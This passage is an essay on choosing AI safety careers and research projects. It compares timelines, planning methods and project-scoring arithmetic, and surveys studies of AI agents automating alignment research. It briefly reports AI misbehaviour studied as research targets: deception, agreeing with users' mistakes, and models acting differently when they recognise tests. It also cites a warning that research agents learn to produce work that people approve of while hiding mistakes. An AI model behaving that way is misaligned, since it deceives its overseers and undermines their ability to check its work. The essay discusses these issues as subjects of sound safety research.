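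A fairly small change in belief can change which career a person should choose. Suppose technical research and governance are equally important, and a year of effort makes 3 units of progress on technical research and 2 on governance. A person who would be equally good at both should choose research. If she later swaps the two estimates, she should choose governance instead. The more closely someone follows this reasoning, the more her career depends on estimates that can change within a year or two.

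How much a reader lost by following the original advice depends on how she followed it. The essay recommended trying technical research for a few months, and an appendix by another writer suggested starting with six hours on one open problem, how to get an AI system to report what it knows. If those were among the worst six hours of her week, technical research might not be for her. A reader who started this way lost very little when the advice changed, while one who had started a five-year PhD because of the essay would still have had most of it ahead of her.

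Her technical knowledge might have been useful in governance, but perhaps less than she hoped. Before the reversal, a commenter had persuaded the author to soften his claim that people going into policy should learn the technical field first. Months spent studying machine learning alone could even set back a policy career by taking time away from learning about policy.

Advice addressed to thousands of people can also undermine its own premise if enough of them follow it. The essay recommended technical research partly because so few people did it. If 200 readers had joined a field of 100 to 200 people, the field would have been far less neglected, and the next reader would have had less reason to join.

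### One engineer's choice under short and long timelines

Career advice in 2026 depends heavily on when people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) says transformative AI is quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040, and that a long plateau is very unlikely. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Todd in May, reports that Todd still plans for three scenarios, ranging from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades.

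A hypothetical 28-year-old software engineer has managed a small team at a payments company for three years. She first works backwards from her goal, which is that AI companies don't release dangerous models. That requires good tests, which require organisations able to run them. Todd says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing the list would take roughly four to seven and a half years. He mentioned this as a reason to donate, so she should ask METR whether it lacks money or suitable applicants.

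If AI safety lacks people to lead research, a person choosing a career could train to become a research lead. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that someone who could get into a top-ten machine-learning PhD programme would be on track to become one. Suppose the training takes five years, and she does nothing useful for safety in that time.

Working forwards, she finds that strong software engineers can apply right away for jobs contributing to experiments, even without a background in machine learning. Todd advises people who want to move into the field within months to take an introductory course, complete a project they can show to employers and apply widely. She should also ask organisations what she could do in the next three months to become the best candidate. This is similar to Perez's advice that beginners start on something plausible instead of reading for months.

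To compare the PhD with starting now, she can assume that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year and that her work stops mattering when it arrives. A commenter on the withdrawn essay proposed this kind of model. The odds of arrival are about even within five years if the annual chance is 13 per cent, and within twenty years if it is 3.5 per cent.

On the short timeline, she has about a 50 per cent chance of finishing the PhD in time to use it. Over a 35-year career, the PhD would have to make her about twice as productive in each later year to be worth the wait. On the long timeline, it would have to make her about 1.3 times as productive. If she gives the two timelines equal weight, the figure is about 1.4, which is closer to the long-timeline figure because she would have many more years to use her training on that timeline. If a year of work is worth three times as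 much on the short timeline, perhaps because fewer people have had time to prepare, the figure rises to about 1.6.

The model undervalues the PhD because she might publish useful safety research as a student, but it also overvalues it because she would improve in a job too. In the commenter's own version, productivity grew by 30 per cent a year, up to a hundred times its starting level. With a 5 per cent annual chance of transformative AI, a year's delay then reduced a person's lifetime impact by 6.6 per cent, so a year of training was worthwhile if it raised her later productivity by about 7 per cent. The essay's author replied that the danger might be lower in the next decade and higher afterwards. With an annual chance of 2 per cent for ten years and 7 per cent after that, the loss from a year's delay rose to about 8 per cent.

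In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a 2026 podcast interview, Todd says he would rather people ask when their own impact will peak than when a particular kind of AI will arrive. A senior government official may already be near that peak and should probably act now on either timeline. The engineer is still improving quickly, so she has more reason to invest in skills. Todd thinks all but the most extreme short timelines leave some time for that.

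She applies for several jobs and gets two offers, one to write code for experiments and one to run operations at a testing organisation. She is better at the first, but operations may be harder to fill. Todd says many of the organisations 80,000 Hours has surveyed describe communications, management, hiring, accounting and similar work as a bottleneck. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS, says on the podcast Into AI Safety that "amplifiers" are the easiest opportunity for people trying to build the field. Amplifiers make other researchers more productive, for example by managing them well.

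This is useful evidence about demand, but Todd gave no figures in the interview, and an organisation can report a shortage without having many vacancies. Suppose the employers tell her that she would be worth 10 units a year as an engineer (the next candidate would be worth 9) and 7 in operations (the next candidate would be worth 3). She would add 1 unit as an engineer and 4 in operations. But suppose also that, if she takes the engineering job, the engineer she displaces is certain to fill a vacancy elsewhere that is worth 8 units and would otherwise stay empty. Her taking the engineering job would then add 9 units in total, compared with 4 for operations. She needs to know what the other candidates will do before she can be confident about either offer.

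If she can't find out, the advantage of the operations job is that she can start now and build management skills that will still be useful if timelines are longer. AI systems may take over routine coding sooner than managing a team, though nobody knows how much sooner. She could apply for PhD programmes during her first year to find out whether a good one will take her, and review her choice twelve months after she starts the job. Before starting, she should write down what would make her leave, such as an offer from a top programme together with evidence that METR and similar organisations can't find research leads.

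## When to use which, and how to combine them

Most researchers will have reason to use both methods at different times, as Perez does. The better choice depends on both the project and the person doing it.

### Conditions that favour each direction

Forward-chaining works best when experiments are quick. If a researcher gets a result every day, a week of planning means five fewer experiments, and those five would probably teach her more than the planning. If each experiment takes three months, a week of planning takes less than a tenth as long as one experiment. She will get only eight results in two years, so she should think hard about which questions to ask.

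Experiments don't help with some choices, such as which demonstration of an AI failure would matter to policymakers. For those, Perez suggests asking people who work closely with policymakers.

Backchaining suits crowded areas, because other groups have probably done the easy experiments already. Perez recommends reading for about a day to find out how crowded an area is. A researcher will learn more from her own experiments if little of the earlier work is relevant to her problem, but she should keep reading if a lot of it is, since she can learn from other people's results with almost no effort.

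Forward-chaining is a better choice for a while after a new model comes out, even in a crowded area, because the model raises questions that nobody has had time to study. A new model can also make an earlier plan, made by backchaining, practical. Perez gives the example of AI safety via debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. If a new model made debate much easier to study, he would consider pausing another project for a week to try it. A researcher could keep a list of important projects that were too difficult when she thought of them, and review it whenever a better model comes out.

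Access to a mentor also makes forward-chaining safer, since a beginner needs someone to tell her when a result is unimportant. The mentor doesn't have to be right about everything. Perez has seen people learn a lot from working with researchers who hold strong and controversial views, such as Hendrycks, and some of Perez's own collaborators later left for directions they liked better. Backchaining doesn't solve the problem for a beginner without a mentor, because nobody will correct her plan either. She is probably better off taking a problem that an experienced researcher has already described.

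Backchaining is more useful when there is a deadline, at least for choosing the problem. In the 2024 interview, Perez said that AI companies' safety policies required them to solve certain problems before they built more capable models, so researchers had to tackle problems in a particular order. But a close deadline also rules out slow methods. If a company needs a defence in four months, its researchers should backchain to identify the kind of attack the defence has to stop, then try whatever defences they can build quickly.

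These conditions often conflict. A researcher may work in a crowded area where experiments are fast, or face a deadline in an area where every experiment is slow. Choosing the problem and the method separately helps, because crowding and deadlines mostly affect which problem is worth her time, while the speed of experiments mostly affects how much she should plan her approach.

### Whether ideas or execution limit progress

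Perez suspects that he and his critics disagree partly because they have different beliefs about what limits progress in alignment. He thinks at least some promising research programmes are understaffed, and that a fast, capable team could double the good work on one of them. Forward-chaining suits such a programme because other people have already worked out why it matters. If none of the existing programmes can solve the hard part of alignment, doubling the work on them achieves little, and the field needs new ideas. Perez accepts this, and tells people who don't like his research to ignore his advice on choosing projects.

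He recommends an essay by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers for thinking about when a person will add more through ideas or through execution. Dettmers asks who deserves credit for an idea's impact, rather than who had the idea first. He imagines a person who has thought of every idea in deep learning but cannot speak, write or program. Nobody benefits from her ideas, so she gets no credit. He then adds a second person who can explain the ideas to everyone and a third who can make them work. None of the three could have achieved anything without the other two, so Dettmers gives each a third of the credit.

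If many people share a role, they divide its third of the credit. If one person supplies the ideas, 1,000 explain them and 1,000 implement them, the person with the ideas gets 1/3 of the credit and each of the others gets 1/3,000. If 1,000 people had ideas and only one could implement them, the implementer would get the 1/3. So a person who wants to make a large difference should look for the role that the fewest people are filling.

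However, a person's share of credit can differ from her counterfactual impact. Under Dettmers's rule, a second person with ideas would get 1/6 of the credit even if the first had already thought of all the same ideas. The 1,001st implementer would get 1/3,003 even if she built a tool that the other 1,000 were waiting for. Scarcity is a good reason to consider a role, but a researcher still has to ask what one more person would add.

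Dettmers also considers a chain of three people. The first has all the ideas but can explain them only to the second, who can explain them only to the third, who explains them to the world. He divides the credit using PageRank, a formula for ranking web pages by the links between them, and the second person gets the most, at 43 per cent. Another formula might give a different answer, but this middle role exists in AI safety. Someone who understands both the theory and the engineering could turn a much-discussed idea into an experiment, even without being the best at either.

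Different parts of AI safety have different shortages. METR's backlog of about 30 potentially valuable projects suggests that model testing is short of people or money to carry out existing ideas. Jones's unsuccessful search for a plan covering the whole problem suggests a shortage of ideas about what happens later. A researcher should therefore ask which shortage her own area has. If her colleagues can name five good experiments that nobody has time to run, the area probably needs help carrying out existing ideas.

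### What changes when AI agents run the experiments

Carrying out research has become much easier when success can be clearly measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared their results. Each attempt was scored on several benchmarks, and the researchers threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

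For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. The comparison slightly favored the agents, because only they could learn from each result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat.

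Chen and colleagues then tested whether the agents needed a person to choose their direction. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. But people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and those choices mattered. When agents targeted a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

This evidence may mean that forward-chaining has become more attractive, because a researcher can now try so many things. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of research "taste", a sense of which ideas will work. In it, nine agents tried to help a strong model learn from a much weaker teacher. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's best in seven days. After five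 more days and about $18,000, the agents had closed 97 per cent. The agents made much less progress when they all began from the same place, because they soon settled on similar ideas. A researcher who uses agents to explore should therefore start them in different directions, even vague ones.

That success did not carry over to a larger model. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems it uses to train its products, the improvement was not statistically significant. Anthropic tested only one method, in a simple way, but the result suggests that a small-scale search can find a method that works only in the setting where it was found.

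The other reading is that choosing the right question now matters more, because agents are much worse at research without a fixed score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and firmly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

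The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they then ran small, weak tests and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on, and they finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. The authors knew that agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. There were only two papers, though Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same faults when they repeated one of the tests with a different model.

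These agents had trouble with the decisions a forward-chainer makes after each result, such as whether to continue, change direction or stop. Some evidence suggests models are improving at this. *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher chose a poor next step. An AI judge that knew how each session ended preferred the model's next step to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time for the best model of April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the models may do worse than researchers on ordinary decisions.

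Models are also poor at comparing research proposals, although people find this harder than they might expect. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to score proposals written by an AI model. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. On 92 comparisons with a clear preference, they estimate that experts would be right 77 per cent of the time. The best model was right 60 per cent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. A researcher's own judgement is therefore most useful when one option is clearly better, and she should discuss a close choice with a colleague before relying on it.

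If AI agents take over experiments, a researcher can try more ideas, but choosing questions becomes a larger share of her work. Suppose a project takes her 20 days: one to choose the question, 18 to run experiments and one to check the result. With agents running the experiments, she can finish ten projects in that time. She then spends half her time choosing questions, up from a twentieth, and the other half checking results. Anthropic's researchers hope that handing over well-specified problems will leave people more time for vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgement.

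Checking may be the hardest part. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents learn to produce research people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but alignment researchers may discover one only after a company has released a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues also consider steering a body of research hard to supervise, because people often misjudge which directions are worth pursuing.

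Experiments that take little effort help most when the researcher has a test she trusts. She has one for the faults that Chen and colleagues studied, so she can let agents try hundreds of methods and check the best ones on unseen tests. When no such test exists, her time is better spent working back from the danger to something agents could usefully measure.

### Arnold's combined rule

Arnold, who disagreed with Vaintrob about how much planning is useful, requires his own plans to satisfy both methods. A plan has to trace back from key problems he thinks somebody must eventually solve, and lead forward through near-term goals he can reach, with reasonably good feedback along the way. Without reachable goals, a project may never get started, and without a connection to a key problem, it may drift.

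If the feedback doesn't exist yet, Arnold tries to create it, for example by finding a smaller version of the problem that he can test. He is careful not to take this too far, because Wentworth found that he wasted time in predictable ways when he concentrated too much on feedback. Arnold also tries to produce something fairly regularly that outsiders can use or criticise, and checks that the plan as a whole still seems healthy and hasn't become extreme or fragile.

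His plans contain less detail the further ahead they go. A researcher who wants to know whether models behave differently during tests might write:

- **This week:** compare a model's answers to 100 pairs of requests, one version of each resembling a test.
- **Next month:** find out whether recognising the tests explains any difference.
- **By the end of the project:** produce a method that another team can use to correct a model's test results.
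- **After that:** a company or regulator uses the corrected results when it decides whether to allow a release.

She can start the first step tomorrow, though she will probably have to rewrite the third. The last line is only a sketch, but it gives her a reason not to build the method around a company's private tools, which a regulator could not use.

The rule removes most ideas. If 10 of a researcher's 100 ideas trace back to a key problem and 30 offer good feedback, only about 3 will do both, assuming the two qualities are unrelated. If important problems tend to have worse feedback, there may be none. She then has to invent a better test, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team does when it looks for a proxy task, or accept slow feedback on an important problem. Arnold presents the rule as how he works, and nobody has compared people who follow it with people who don't.

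### Lists of problems for other people to solve

People can combine the two methods by dividing the work. Some researchers work back from the danger and publish a list of problems, and others choose from it according to their skills. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists problems that members of the company's alignment team thought important, including many that they wanted somebody to work on but had no capacity to study themselves. One suggestion is to look for inputs that a strong model understands and a weaker one does not, because the strong model may behave in surprising ways on them. The team members knew of no earlier work on this.

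Karnofsky has published a list of important, actionable questions about AI. For each one, he explains what people could do with an answer, how someone might begin, and who is already working on it. One question is which experimental results would change many people's minds about how difficult alignment is. He suggests starting with a naive proposal for an experiment, listing everything wrong with it, and fixing it until it would be informative.

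Karnofsky thought newcomers need help because only a tiny share of research is both relevant to the hardest parts of alignment and clear enough for them to join. Some work fits normal academic practice but misses the hardest parts, while other work aims at them but makes no sense to intelligent outsiders. When he wrote the list, he knew of fewer than ten people who were explicitly comparing research programmes to find the most valuable. Such comparisons could help many others. For example, if a list took four months to write and raised 40 readers' chances of choosing a project that matters from 10 to 15 per cent, it would lead to two more such projects on average.

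A reader still has to choose from the list, and her comparative advantage depends on who else is choosing. If every engineer picks the same appealing problem from it, that area becomes crowded. Anthropic calls its list a "tasting menu", not a complete account of the field, so a problem missing from it may still be important. Lists also go out of date. Anthropic's includes training a strong model with a weak teacher, a problem on which Anthropic's agents later made rapid progress.

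Before starting, a reader can write to the people who proposed the problem to ask whether they still want an answer and who else is working on it. Mentored programmes make this easier. SPAR's *Research Projects* listed 137 projects for spring 2026, each with a named supervisor.

### Comparing three projects

Suppose a researcher has three projects in mind, each of which would take six months:

- **Project A** repeats a popular safety test on a newly released model.
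- **Project B** develops a new theory of how a model's goals change as it becomes more capable.
- **Project C** builds a method for correcting the results of models that recognise tests.

For each, she estimates the chance that the project succeeds, the chance that success would matter, and the chance that nobody else would do the work. She then multiplies the three:

| Project | Succeeds | Success matters | Nobody else would do it | Product |
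|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.048 |

Forward-chaining provides evidence for the first estimate and backchaining for the second, but she has to ask other researchers about the third. She would choose A if she looked only at the chance of success, or B if she looked only at importance. C comes first although it is not the best on any single estimate.

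C's lead over B is too small to mean much. If she halves her estimate that B's success would matter, from 0.5 to 0.25, B falls to 0.0225 and C is more than twice as good. If she raises it to 0.54, B moves slightly ahead. But A stays in third place even if she has underestimated its importance by a factor of five, so she can drop A with some confidence and choose between B and C. The comparison assumes that all three would do the same amount of good if they mattered. If B would do twice as much, she should double its product.

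A one-week pilot could help her decide. Suppose a pilot of B has a 20 per cent chance of going well, which would raise B's chance of success to 40 per cent. If it goes badly, the chance falls to 2.5 per cent. She should choose B after a good pilot, when it is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18, and C after a bad one. On average, the pilot gives her 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.048, or about 0.074, compared with 0.048 if she starts C straight away. This is about 55 per cent better, for one week out of 26. Even with the lower estimate of B's importance, the improvement is about 18 per cent.

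A pilot of A would be pointless. Even if it showed that A was certain to succeed, A would still be worth only 0.01. The pilot would fail Sherburn's check in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* because no result would change the decision.

Agents could change the answer for A by making A much quicker to do. If she could finish A in a day, including the checking, that day would be worth 0.008, while each of C's 130 working days is worth about 0.0004, so she should do A first. However, other people can use agents too, so the chance that nobody else would do A may fall sharply. If that chance falls below about 1 per cent, she should leave A to them.

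If the pilot goes well and she chooses B, she should decide before she begins what would make her stop, because later she will always be able to think of one more thing to try. According to the calculation, if B has six months of work left, it is better than C only while its chance of success is above about 11 per cent. If B needs three more months, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent, because she would be free to start something else sooner. The months she has already spent don't affect the threshold.

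She will find it hard to judge midway through a project whether her chances are 8 or 12 per cent, so she should turn the threshold into something she can observe. For example, she could decide to switch to C unless, by the end of week eight, her theory correctly predicts how training will change the goals of at least two of three small models that she has not used to develop it. She can give the rule to a colleague and schedule a meeting with them for that week.
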